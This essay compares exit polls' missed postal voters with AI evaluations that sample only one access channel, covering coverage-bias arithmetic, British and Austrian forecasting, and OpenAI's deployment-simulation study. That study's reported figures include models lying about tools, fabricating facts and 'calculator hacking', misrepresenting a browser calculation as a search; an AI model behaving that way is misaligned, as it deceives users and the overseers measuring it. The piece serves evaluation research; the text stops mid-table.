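# Can an AI evaluation drawn from one access channel be corrected for the channels it missed? The comparison with exit polls and postal votes

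## How polls and evaluations miss part of what they measure

An exit poll surveys voters as they leave a polling place. News organisations commission exit polls to help explain an election, including who turned out, which groups backed which candidate, and what worried them. An AI evaluation measures how a model behaves, for instance how often it answers correctly or deceives the person using it. Both use samples, which may come from only one channel, meaning one route by which people vote (in person on the day, early, or by post) or by which people and programs reach a model. An interviewer outside a polling place never meets the people who voted by post. Similarly, reading conversations from a consumer chat app tells an evaluator nothing directly about how the same model behaves inside a company's software.

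For more than twenty years, American pollsters have been working around the postal votes that exit polls miss. AI evaluators came much later to their own gap, the access channels that an evaluation misses. Whether the pollsters' remedies would also work for them depends on how similar the two situations are.

### The interview at the door

The American television networks began running exit polls in the 1970s. The pollster draws a sample of precincts, the smallest voting districts, and sends at least one interviewer to each, according to *Explaining Exit Polls* (2022), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The interviewer approaches voters at a fixed interval as they come out, perhaps every third or every fifth, depending on how many people the pollster expects at that location. Because the interval is fixed, the interviewer doesn't choose whom to ask.

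A voter who agrees to take part gets a clipboard and a paper questionnaire, fills it in alone, folds it and drops it in a box. The questionnaire usually has fewer than 25 questions, covering the person's vote, opinions on the issues, and characteristics such as age and education. Nobody reads the answers in front of the voter, which matters because the law lets people keep their vote secret.

Pollsters also choose precincts by a rule. SSRS (2025), the research firm that now runs the poll for the main American networks and the Associated Press, picked 30 locations each in New Jersey, New York City and Virginia for the November 2025 elections. A precinct's chance of selection was proportional to its election-day turnout a year earlier, and the firm aimed for at least 50 completed questionnaires per location, or at least 1,500 per area. Busier precincts were more likely to be picked, but each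 one picked contributed about the same number of interviews, so voters in busy and quiet precincts had roughly the same chance of being interviewed.

Exit polls are worth the trouble because people leaving a polling place have certainly voted. A pollster who telephones before an election has to guess which respondents will vote, and respondents predict this poorly themselves. About 75 percent of those who call themselves very likely to vote do so, according to Trussler (2024) in *The Past, Present, and Future of Exit Polls*, a talk to survey researchers. Trussler, a data scientist who also works on NBC's election-night desk, said that interviewing voters as they leave would be "perfect" if everyone voted in person and agreed to answer.

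An exit poll's strength is that it interviews people as they leave the polling place on election day, but this also means it misses anyone who voted by post or at an early-voting centre in October. Sampling voters at shorter intervals or hiring more interviewers won't change that. In California in 2025, SSRS sent no interviewers to polling places because so few Californians still vote there on election day.

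Interviews at polling places miss these voters, but modern US exit polls add other surveys to reach them. WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, describes a plan for the November 2026 midterms that combines about 25,000 interviews at polling places with some 75,000 by phone and online before election day.

Exit-poll interviews at polling places on election day miss people who vote early or by post, a group that used to be small. AAPOR puts it at about 16 percent of voters in the 2000 presidential election and 42 percent in 2016. *What you need to know about Election Day exit polls* (Merkle, 2024), written for ABC News, gives about 70 percent for 2020, which matches the 69.4 percent in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Presidential Election Voting Report* (2022). The pandemic explains much of that peak, but the share did not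 return to its earlier level afterwards. Returns from election officials, compiled by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025), show that 37.4 percent of voters in 2024 voted in person on election day, so more than 60 percent of voters were still out of reach of interviewers at polling places that day.

An exit poll conducted only at polling places on election day could still be accurate if the majority of voters it missed voted like the minority it could reach. In 2020 the two groups voted differently. In a Pew Research Center survey (2020), 37 percent of Trump voters reported voting in person on election day, compared with 17 percent of Biden voters.

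### The routes to a model

A large language model also reaches its users through several channels. Many people use the interface, an app or web page where they type a question and read a reply. Developers use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its output. Companies buy enterprise products, which may link the model to internal documents and systems. In coding agents, the model works on a software project by reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. This use of tools over many steps is called agentic use, and it can also occur in the other channels.

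Electoral channels differ mainly in who uses them. A postal ballot lists the same candidates as a ballot cast at a polling station, and it counts equally. Access channels to a model can differ in more ways, and an evaluator has to distinguish four things.

First, the requests differ by channel. A person in a chat app might ask for advice about a landlord. A developer's program might send ten thousand invoices with the same instruction attached to each. A coding agent spends much of its time on text that no person wrote for it, such as error messages and the contents of files. This difference is the closest parallel to exit polls and postal votes, because it concerns who and what arrives through each channel.

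Then there is the software around the model, which can change the reply even when the request is identical. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the interface and the API. The precautions that they took give an idea of how much lies between a user and a model:

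- The interface places a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. A default API request has none.
- The interface may call tools such as web search. The Stanford team could switch these off in ChatGPT and Claude but not in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search.
- Memory and chat history can colour a reply, so they disabled both and opened a fresh browser profile for every trial.
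- A provider may route different accounts or requests to different variants of a model without announcing it. The team used one network and one subscription tier per provider, and still could not rule this out.

Filters on the output are a further layer, and one that outsiders cannot see into.

The model version may also differ between the interface and the API. Providers do not generally disclose which checkpoint, or saved state of a model, produced a given reply in the interface, so Wang and colleagues had to match products to API names as best they could. The closest API name for GPT 5.4 Thinking included a date, 5 March 2026, but the one for GPT 5.3 Instant ended in "latest", which does not identify a fixed version. Elections have no equivalent problem, which would require that some postal voters might have received last month's list of candidates and that the pollster could not check.

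Finally, the same mistake can have different consequences in different channels. A person reading a wrong answer in a chat window may notice it, but an agent with access to live systems can act on the mistake before anyone reads it. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how engineers at Nubank, a digital bank, first test changes to its customer-service agents, which work through the bank's own tools, in simulation. The test agent chose and sequenced its tool calls as it would in service, but the tools that depend on stored data returned synthetic responses in the right format. This setup caught failed tool calls but was not meant to show what a bad call would have done to a customer's account.

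One limit of the comparison with voting is that votes count equally whether cast by post or in person, while AI failures may differ greatly in harm. A failure rate counts a failure in a chat and a failure in a payment system as one case each, so an estimate of the overall rate can be correct and still hide a serious problem in one channel.

### What falls outside the frame

In survey statistics, a sampling frame is the set of cases from which a sample can be drawn. Coverage bias is the error that arises when cases outside the frame differ from those inside it. The frame for an exit poll is the people who vote in person on election day.

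AI evaluations also have frames, though their publishers seldom state them. One exception is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method called deployment simulation. The method takes real conversations that users had with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the share that fails is the forecast of how often the new model will fail after release.

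For nearly all of their experiments, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), employees' conversations and "temporary" chats. They also left out any conversation with a file attached, because their processing system could not handle attachments. About 1.3 million conversations remained, from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Within those limits, they drew uniformly at random from the eligible user messages. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

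Evaluators outside the company usually have less data. Conversations are private and laboratories generally cannot share them, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, so outsiders use public collections of chat logs or send their own test questions. Those who send questions through the API have the opposite gap, because they test the model through the developers' channel, but readers take the scores as a description of the chatbot.

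Coverage bias is easy to confuse with nonresponse, the error that arises when people in the frame are approached but refuse to take part. According to AAPOR, slightly fewer than half of the voters whom exit-poll interviewers approach agree to take part. If one party's supporters refuse more often than the other's, the poll underestimates that party's support. Interviewers note the sex, race and approximate age of each person who refuses, and analysts then give more weight to similar people who did answer. Interviewers at the polling place have no such record of postal voters, because they never meet them.

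Refusal is less of a problem for evaluators who work from logs than for pollsters, because evaluators can read any stored conversation they sample. The closest equivalent is a user's choice to withhold data from model training. That choice removes all of the user's conversations before sampling begins, so in OpenAI's study it is a coverage problem rather than refusal.

Chance error arises because any random sample differs somewhat from the population it came from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. SSRS publishes the margins it expects for its combined survey. If about half of voters hold an opinion, a sample of 100 gives a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. The margin is 4.1 points with 1,000 voters and 2.0 with 4,000, so quadrupling the sample roughly halves it. Newspapers print this margin beside a poll, but it does not account for voters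 the survey had no way to reach.

### The size of the error

Coverage bias has a simple formula. Let w be the share of all cases that lie outside the frame. Let r_s be the rate of some outcome among the sampled channels, and r_u the rate among the unsampled ones. The overall rate R is then the average of the two, each counted according to its share:

R = (1 − w)r_s + w·r_u

An evaluator who has only r_s and reports it as the overall rate makes an error of r_s − R. Put the right-hand side of the formula in place of R, and the error comes to

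r_s − R = w(r_s − r_u)

The error is a product, so it is zero if nothing is missing or if the missing cases fail at the same rate as the sampled ones. A small unsampled share can cause more error than a large one if its failure rate is far enough from the sampled rate. The two rates must count the same kind of failure by the same standard, and w must be a share of the same units, whether those are conversations, requests or completed tasks. If several channels are missing, r_u is the average of their rates, weighted by each channel's use.

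Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations in a chat app, which evaluators sampled, and in 50 of every 100,000 in the channels they did not sample. If the unsampled channels carry 40 percent of all use (w = 0.4), the overall rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 per 100,000. Evaluators who report 10 understate the overall rate by 16 per 100,000, or a factor of 2.6. If the unsampled channels carried 70 percent of use, the overall rate would be 38 per 100,000.

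The formula does not include sample size. Suppose the evaluators in the example had 1.3 million chat conversations, as many as Williams and colleagues analysed in all. If the conversations were independent draws, chance would shift the measured rate of 10 failures per 100,000 by a little under 2 either way, at the 95 percent level. Thirteen million conversations would reduce that to about 0.5. The extra data would make the evaluators more confident in the measured rate, which would still be 16 below the true rate of 26.

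The same arithmetic works for real votes. Biden won the 2020 popular vote by about 51 percent to 47. Combining that result with Pew's figures on the voting methods each candidate's supporters used, and leaving out minor candidates, gives Trump about 67 percent of people who voted in person on election day and about 41 percent of everyone else, who made up about 73 percent of the electorate. A poll that sampled only in-person election-day voters, even perfectly, would have overstated Trump's support by 0.73 × (67 − 41), or about 19 points. Pew's figures are self-reported, so this estimate is rough, but an error of that size is far larger than any margin of error SSRS publishes for a sample of a few thousand. The networks' 2020 exit poll avoided it by also surveying people who had not voted in person on election day.

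In the electoral case, all the terms can be filled in afterwards, because someone surveyed the postal voters and officials counted the ballots. An evaluator with only chat data has r_s and perhaps a guess at w, but the data put almost no limit on r_u. In the invented example, if nothing were known about the unsampled 40 percent of use, the overall rate could be anywhere from 6 per 100,000, with no failures there, to just over 40,000 per 100,000, with a failure every time. Nobody would believe the upper end, but the grounds for rejecting it come from knowledge outside the sample, and any correction has to use knowledge of that kind.

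Pollsters have three ways to correct for a missed channel, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Analysts can estimate r_u from the sampled channel, either by giving some of its cases more weight or by assuming that the difference between channels has not changed. They can draw a separate sample from the missed channel, as pollsters do when they telephone people who vote by post. Or they can wait for the outcome and adjust the estimate to fit it, using the official count after an election or the failure rate in real use after a model's release.

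## The case for correcting results without sampling the missing channel

About one in six British voters votes by post, and the exit poll's interviewers meet none of them. Yet at five of the six general elections from 2005 to 2024, the poll's forecast for the largest party was within four seats of the result, in a House of Commons of about 650. This record is the best argument for estimating a missing channel from one that researchers can reach. The exit poll's method relies on an assumption that AI evaluators with only chat data would also have to make.

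### Returning to the same polling stations

British forecasters use the exit poll to measure how far each party's support has risen or fallen since the last election, not how many people voted for it. The statistician David Firth developed the approach with the political scientist John Curtice, and the BBC and ITV adopted it jointly in 2005.

Roger Mortimore, who chose polling stations for the pollster Ipsos MORI, told The Governance Podcast that almost everybody votes Conservative at many stations and almost everybody votes Labour at many others. The broadcasters can pay for about 140 stations out of some 40,000, so a random sample could easily contain too many of one kind. Pollsters can't check the sample against past results, because British officials don't publish results for individual stations. But the change in a party's support between two elections varies much less from place to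 place than the level of support does, so a small number of stations can measure the change fairly well.

Measuring change at a polling station takes two readings, and the only earlier one is from the previous exit poll, so interviewers go back to the same places. In 2017 they returned to all 141 stations from 2015 and added three, according to *Surprise, surprise! (again)* (Curtice, Fisher and colleagues, 2017). About 30,000 people marked a copy of the ballot paper and dropped it into a mock ballot box.

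That gave the analysts 144 local changes, from which they had to forecast the winner in each of Great Britain's 632 constituencies. They worked in four steps:

1. They fitted regression models, equations that relate the change in each party's support to the character of a constituency. In 2017 the Conservatives did relatively well against Labour in seats that Labour held and where most people had voted to leave the European Union, so the analysts built that into the equations.
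2. They applied the equations to every constituency apart from a few unusual contests, and added the predicted changes to the result there in 2015. This gave each party a predicted share of the vote in each seat.
3. They turned the shares into probabilities of winning. A party on 43 percent with a rival on 42 has little more than an even chance.
4. They added up the probabilities, so that two seats in which a party has a 50 percent chance count as one seat in the forecast.

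The forecast was 314 Conservative seats, and the party won 318. Without the modelling, the analysts would have assumed the same movement everywhere and forecast 300. Their 95 percent interval, which they calculated by repeatedly simulating new interview data, ran from 297 to 330 seats.

Other years went about as well. The forecast for the largest party was exactly right in 2005 and 2010. In 2015 it was 15 seats short, with 316 forecast for the Conservatives and 331 won. For 2019, University of Liverpool's *Election 2024* (2024) gives a forecast of 368 and a result of 365. In 2024, after 21,514 interviews at 133 stations, the forecast gave Labour 410 seats, and the party won 412 by Ipsos's count. The forecast was less accurate for smaller parties that year. It gave the Liberal Democrats 61 seats and Reform UK 13, but they won 72 and five.

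The people who run the poll are wary of this record. Firth called the results of 2005, 2010, 2017 and 2019 "unwarrantably accurate" and thinks an error of 5 to 15 seats for the main parties is more typical. Kuha (2015), one of the analysts, described a forecast within 20 seats as a reasonable ambition. Some local errors also cancel out in a seat total, so the record is good evidence for the whole procedure but much weaker evidence for how it handles postal votes.

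### What has to stay constant

The analysts treat postal voters as they treat the one in five people who refuse an interview. Postal voters may well prefer different parties, but if the difference is the same at every election, subtracting one exit poll from the next removes it. Curtice, Fisher and colleagues (2017) state this assumption in *Focus*, where they take the change in a party's popularity among postal voters to be "much the same" as the change among people who vote in person.

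Let s be a party's share of the vote among people who vote in person, and u its share among postal voters, with 1 for the last election and 2 for the present one. The stable-gap assumption is

u₂ − s₂ = u₁ − s₁

or, rearranged, u₂ − u₁ = s₂ − s₁. Suppose a party had 40 percent of the in-person vote last time and 46 percent of the postal vote. If interviewers now find it on 37 percent, the assumption puts it on 43 percent among postal voters, whom nobody has asked.

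The forecasters use the exit poll only to measure change, which they add to the last official result. That result counted every valid vote, including postal votes.

If the gap between the two groups moves, the forecasters get the national change wrong. As long as the postal share of the vote, w, has stayed the same, the size of the mistake is

w × [(u₂ − s₂) − (u₁ − s₁)]

With one voter in six voting by post, a gap that widened by six points would put the national figure off by one point. In the American election of 2020, when about 73 percent of voters did not vote in person on election day, the same widening would have produced an error of more than four points. The British record is therefore partly due to the small postal vote.

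The postal share also has to stay constant. Suppose a party always does six points better among postal voters than among polling-station voters, and postal voters grow from 5 to 15 percent of the electorate. The party's national share rises by 0.6 points even if its support within each group stays the same, and interviewers at the polling station would find no change.

A huge increase in postal voting threatened the 2005 exit poll in a similar way, and the forecasters did not trust the gap to cancel out. *Exit polling in a cold climate* (Curtice and Firth, 2008) reports that their methods included collecting postal voters' voting intentions before polling day. Ipsos' *Accuracy of MORI's polling in the 2005 general election* adds that the team used an indirect measurement of postal votes to calculate a "compensating factor". The exact forecast in 2005 therefore owed something to asking postal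 voters, so it is only partial evidence that a poll can do without asking them.

An AI evaluator could borrow the method. Suppose evaluators once measured a model's failure rate as 10 per 100,000 in the chat app and 50 per 100,000 through the API. The next model fails 15 times per 100,000 in the chat app. If the difference of 40 stays constant, it should fail 55 times per 100,000 through the API.

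For rare failures, though, assuming a constant ratio is just as natural, and a ratio of five implies 75. Estimates from the two assumptions diverge quickly when rates double or triple between releases, as some do. Only tests that send the same requests through several channels can show whether either assumption holds. The evaluators would also need that earlier API measurement, whereas British forecasters get their starting point free from the officials who count the votes.

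### Borrowing from similar cases

Reweighting does not need an earlier measurement of the missing channel. Analysts divide the sampled cases into groups, find the rate in each group, and average the rates, weighting each group by its share of the missing channel.

Austria provides a working example. Officials count most in-person votes on election Sunday and most postal votes afterwards, and the polling institute SORA forecasts the postal votes in between. For the October 2017 parliamentary election, SORA (2017) started from the in-person result and added assumptions about how likely different groups were to vote by post. Voters had applied for 889,193 postal voting cards, about a third more than in 2013. SORA gave a margin of error of plus or minus 0.7 percentage points.

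The December 2016 rerun of Austria's presidential run-off gives an idea of how well such a correction can work. According to the provincial government of Salzburg, Alexander Van der Bellen had 51.7 percent before officials counted the postal votes and 53.8 percent afterwards. Preliminary totals from SORA (2016), which included its postal forecast, put him on 53.3 percent, so the forecasters had anticipated about 1.6 of the 2.1 points that postal votes added. In Germany, Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, which works for the broadcaster ZDF, also has to estimate the postal result and combine it with interviews from polling stations.

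In AI, the groups might be kinds of request. Take the invented model from the earlier example, which fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations in a chat app, and suppose that its users make only two kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Failures per 100,000 in the chat app | Share of the chat app | Share of the missing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| Coding | 55 | 10% | 90% |

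The chat app's overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10. For the missing channel, the evaluator keeps the two failure rates and changes the proportions, which gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 55 = 50. In general, if group k makes up a share qₖ of the missing channel and fails at a rate rₖ in the sample, the estimate is the sum of qₖ × rₖ over all the groups. The evaluator has recovered the missing channel's rate knowing only what people use it for, without reading any of its conversations.

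The corrected estimate is less precise, because each coding conversation in the chat sample now stands for nine. A million chat conversations would give about as precise an estimate as 110,000 drawn directly from the missing channel. A company with plenty of chat data may find that loss of precision acceptable.

Two conditions have to hold. The first is overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the missing channel must also occur in the sample. British forecasters leave Northern Ireland out of their model for this reason. The main British parties win no seats there, and interviews in England, Scotland and Wales contain no information about how the local parties are doing, so the forecasters enter the 18 seats under "others". Similarly, if a fifth of the missing channel consists of programs that run a model unattended overnight, and the chat sample has no such cases, an AI evaluator has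 no rate for them to reweight.

The other condition is that requests within each group, such as coding requests, are as likely to go wrong in the chat app as in the missing channel. Suppose the chat app has a safety filter that the API lacks, and that coding requests through the API fail 110 times per 100,000 instead of 55. The true rate in the missing channel is then 99.5 per 100,000, but the evaluator would still calculate 50 and could not detect the error from the chat sample.

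Finer groups make this condition easier to meet, but someone has to think of them first. Mortimore gave the example of constituencies with many farmers. If those constituencies swing differently from everywhere else and the model doesn't account for farming, the forecast for them will be wrong.

### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, shows how much evaluators can learn about an AI model from a sample drawn from one channel. The missing cases are future conversations, since nobody outside the company has used the model yet. Williams and colleagues approximate them by having the model continue conversations that people had with its predecessor.

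Before calculating a forecast, the researchers run an automated audit that searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking yet. They add these to their list and finalize the grader's instructions for every kind on it.

After release, the researchers run the same grader over real conversations with the new model to measure the production rate, which is how often the grader finds the behaviour in actual use. They simulate only one reply per conversation, because simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

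About 700,000 of the roughly 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 came from each of the three releases before it. All came from the filtered ChatGPT traffic, and none from the API.

The strictest test was of GPT-5.4, for which the team registered forecasts in 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's rules restrict, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about tools. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

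Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble in the past, was correct in 7. The 13 cases come from three launches and exclude the dishonesty categories, which that test does not cover.

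Forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation forecasts by Williams and colleagues. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, and a test found no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66). An earlier version of this comparison had looked more promising (p = 0.20), but the team then found that it had copied down GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

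This is less damning than it sounds. When a rate hardly moves, the old rate is an excellent forecast, just as the last election result is an excellent forecast when few people change their minds. Among the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Among the nine steadier categories it was closer in only 3. Companies run tests before a release mainly to catch the large changes. A selection of the figures, per 100,000 replies, gives a sense of the range:

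| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was impressively close, within 5 percent of the new rate. The simulation was far less accurate for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1 in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was that calculator hacking would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but its rate tripled, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 21.

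Williams and colleagues attribute part of the weak results in the steadier categories to a fixed bias in their simulation. The British forecasters' method of measuring change is meant to correct that kind of error. For harassment, the simulated rate fell about 3 percent, from 37.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 36.5 with GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the 36.5 that the team registered.

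However, the same calculation does not always improve the forecast. Across the nine disallowed-content categories for which the team published both simulated rates, it brings four forecasts closer to the truth, moves three further away and leaves two almost unchanged.

### Two sources of error

A forecast of this kind can fail because people send the new model different requests from those they sent the old one, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with it. This made the mix of requests correct by design, so any remaining difference from the production rate, apart from chance, had to come from the simulated environment. For instance, a simulated search tool might return different results from the one in ChatGPT.

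The team could then compare the two simulated runs. Both used GPT-5.4 in the same environment, one with conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and the other with conversations from the GPT-5.4 period. The difference between their results showed how much the change in requests mattered.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the environment had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has since dealt with this.

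It is encouraging for evaluators who hope to reweight chat data that the mix of requests caused so little error, because the mix is what reweighting corrects. But the mix had changed only between one ChatGPT release and another a few months later, and the difference between ChatGPT and the API is presumably larger. The errors from the environment are more worrying. The researchers were imitating their own company's product with its own model, and some mismatch in the set-up still helped to produce a 21-fold error. Chat apps and APIs are deliberately given different system prompts and tools, and reweighting the requests doesn't correct for those differences.

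The timing of the sample also matters. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. That variation may partly reflect OpenAI's changes to the system prompt during that time. The team had drawn its conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

### An old public sample

If the mix of requests matters so little, a quite different set of chats should give similar forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing that their anonymised chats could be published.

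WildChat poorly represents ChatGPT use in 2026. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample that OpenAI used had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were just a single greeting. People who know that strangers will read their chats may also withhold more sensitive questions.

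The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

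Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test with five models and found that 95 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is a wide band, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. When GPT-5.1 responded to the old conversations, it even showed calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in real use, although the models that first answered them came out years before anyone had described the behaviour.

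Here the forecasters used a sample of volunteers, two to three years out of date, in place of current traffic. They lost surprisingly little accuracy, even without reweighting the sample. Such data could help an outside evaluator tell whether a failure is common or very rare in ChatGPT. However, the forecasts were much worse for the behaviours most closely tied to agentic use, and every comparison was between one set of chats and another. WildChat and ChatGPT differ in their users and dates, but both consist of people typing to a chatbot.

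### From ChatGPT to the API

The case for applying these results to the API is reasonable, because the two channels often run the same model or a close relative of it, and some of their traffic is nearly identical. For example, a student may put the same essay question to ChatGPT or to a study app that calls the API. A developer could group API requests by topic and length, estimate each group's failure rate from a ChatGPT simulation, and weight those rates by each group's share of API traffic. Measuring the API once would improve on this, because the developer could then track changes through ChatGPT alone, as British forecasters do with in-person voters.

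The argument weakens as the overlap shrinks. Suppose one ChatGPT conversation in a thousand resembles some common type of API request. A sample of 1.3 million would then contain about 1,300 such conversations, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 of these requests would probably not appear. Even for ordinary chats, OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

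Williams and colleagues do not make this argument. They claim that their forecasts are valid for the filtered ChatGPT traffic they sampled, but make no such claim for the API. They also warn against reading the results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. To simulate a different product, they would sample conversations from it, as they did for OpenAI's internal coding agents. Estimating the API's failure rate from ChatGPT conversations is an extra inference, and it is sound only if the API's requests also appear in ChatGPT and the model handles them the same way in both.

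## The case for sampling every channel directly

A pollster who wants to know how postal voters voted can ask them. This removes the need for a stable gap between channels, since the pollster measures the difference instead of assuming it, and the need for overlap, since every case comes from the channel in question. But people who never walk past an interviewer are hard to find, and American pollsters took about twenty years to develop their current method.

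### Finding voters away from the polling place

The first method was telephone surveys of people planning to vote by post. Edison Research (2020), which ran the exit poll for ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC, had included these surveys since 2004.

Voters at early-voting centres can be interviewed in person as they leave, but interviewers have to come days or weeks earlier than usual. Edison first sent interviewers to early-voting sites in 2018, in Nevada and Tennessee, and planned to cover eight states for the 2020 presidential election. The firm described the 2018 results as highly accurate, but it did so in an announcement of its own product.

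Edison Research's *Exit Poll Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) shows how large the extra work became. In 2020 the firm interviewed more than 100,000 voters. It had interviewers at 200 early-voting centres as well as at election-day precincts, and reached about 30,000 people by telephone.

By the 2024 Republican primaries, the National Election Pool, the networks' polling consortium, was using a registration-based sample for its telephone survey, drawn from the official lists of registered voters. Edison tried to reach people by landline, mobile phone, text message and email, and if one method failed it tried the others. Using several methods also helps to balance the sample by age, because in Edison's experience younger people tend to answer texts and older people tend to answer the telephone.

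AP VoteCast, which the Associated Press used in general elections from 2018 to 2024, sampled from registered voters rather than from people leaving polling places, so voting by post or in person did not affect someone's chance of selection. The survey organisation NORC conducted 139,938 interviews for it in 2024, all by phone or online, according to AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast* (2025). A disadvantage is that registered voters, unlike exit-poll respondents, might not vote, and VoteCast classed 18,879 of its respondents as nonvoters.

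SSRS's Voter Poll, which began in 2025, combines Edison's methods with VoteCast's. WGAU reported that for the midterms of 3 November 2026, the main survey ran in all 50 states from 22 October, and interviewers also stood outside polling places in 15 states on election day. Alaska also had interviewers at early-voting centres.

People who answer such a survey in October may not have voted yet. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) explains that SSRS contacted them again, starting at 5 p.m. on the day before the election, to ask whether, how and for whom they had voted. In 2025, if people didn't respond the second time, SSRS kept their original choice of candidate and assigned them an estimated probability of having voted.

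### Putting the samples together

Once pollsters have a sample from each channel, they average the results, weighting each channel by its share of the vote. Suppose a candidate has 55 percent among election-day voters, 48 percent among early in-person voters and 40 percent among postal voters, and the three groups cast 40, 30 and 30 percent of the votes. The candidate's overall share is 0.4 × 55 + 0.3 × 48 + 0.3 × 40, or 48.4 percent. Interviewing far more people in one channel than its share of the vote would justify affects the precision of this figure but does not bias it.

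The shares are harder to get right. If postal voters in the example made up 35 percent of the electorate and election-day voters also 35, the candidate's true share would be about 47.7 percent, and the poll's estimate would be wrong even though every interview was accurate. Pollsters have to estimate the shares before officials finish counting, and they can't just rely on people to say in advance which voting method they will use. SSRS's review of its first elections, *Modeling the 2025 Electorate and Weighting a Multimode Voter Poll*, concludes that the weighting has to allow for people who misreport whether they will vote early or on election day.

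The same review found that turnout reports sent during the day from the sampled precincts improved the estimates, particularly in New Jersey. The choice of starting model still mattered, since a turnout model based on the 2017 electorate gave more accurate results than one based on 2021. Direct sampling therefore still requires modelling how many people used each channel, but that is easier to check than whom they voted for.

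Weighting also reduces precision. SSRS reported a design effect of 1.75 for its 2025 Virginia survey, so its 4,000 interviews were about as precise as 2,300 from a simple random sample.

### What a few hundred cases can rule out

A small sample of a missing group can improve a poll more than many more interviews with a group the pollster already reaches. In the 2020 election, a perfect poll of election-day voters alone would have overstated Trump's support by about 19 points. If the pollster had added 1,000 interviews with the other 73 percent of voters, they would have added about 3 points of uncertainty to the national figure (0.73 × 4.1, using SSRS's 4.1-point margin of error for a sample that size).

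In AI evaluation the sample often contains no failures at all, and the question is how much a clean result rules out. Suppose a model fails at a rate p, and an evaluator draws n cases at random. If the cases are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with a clean sample, at the usual 95 percent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

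(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of the left side is close to −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 100,000 random cases contain no failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3 per 100,000.

Doctors have a similar problem when a complication hasn't yet occurred in a small group of patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites work in emergency medicine that recommends the rule because a record without complications doesn't mean the risk is zero.

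The rule can be applied to the invented model from the first section, which fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations in a chat app that carries 60 percent of its use. A clean sample from the other 40 percent quickly lowers the upper limit on the overall rate:

| Clean cases from the missing channel | Upper limit in that channel, per 100,000 | Upper limit overall, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 40,006 |
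| 300 | 1,000 | 406 |
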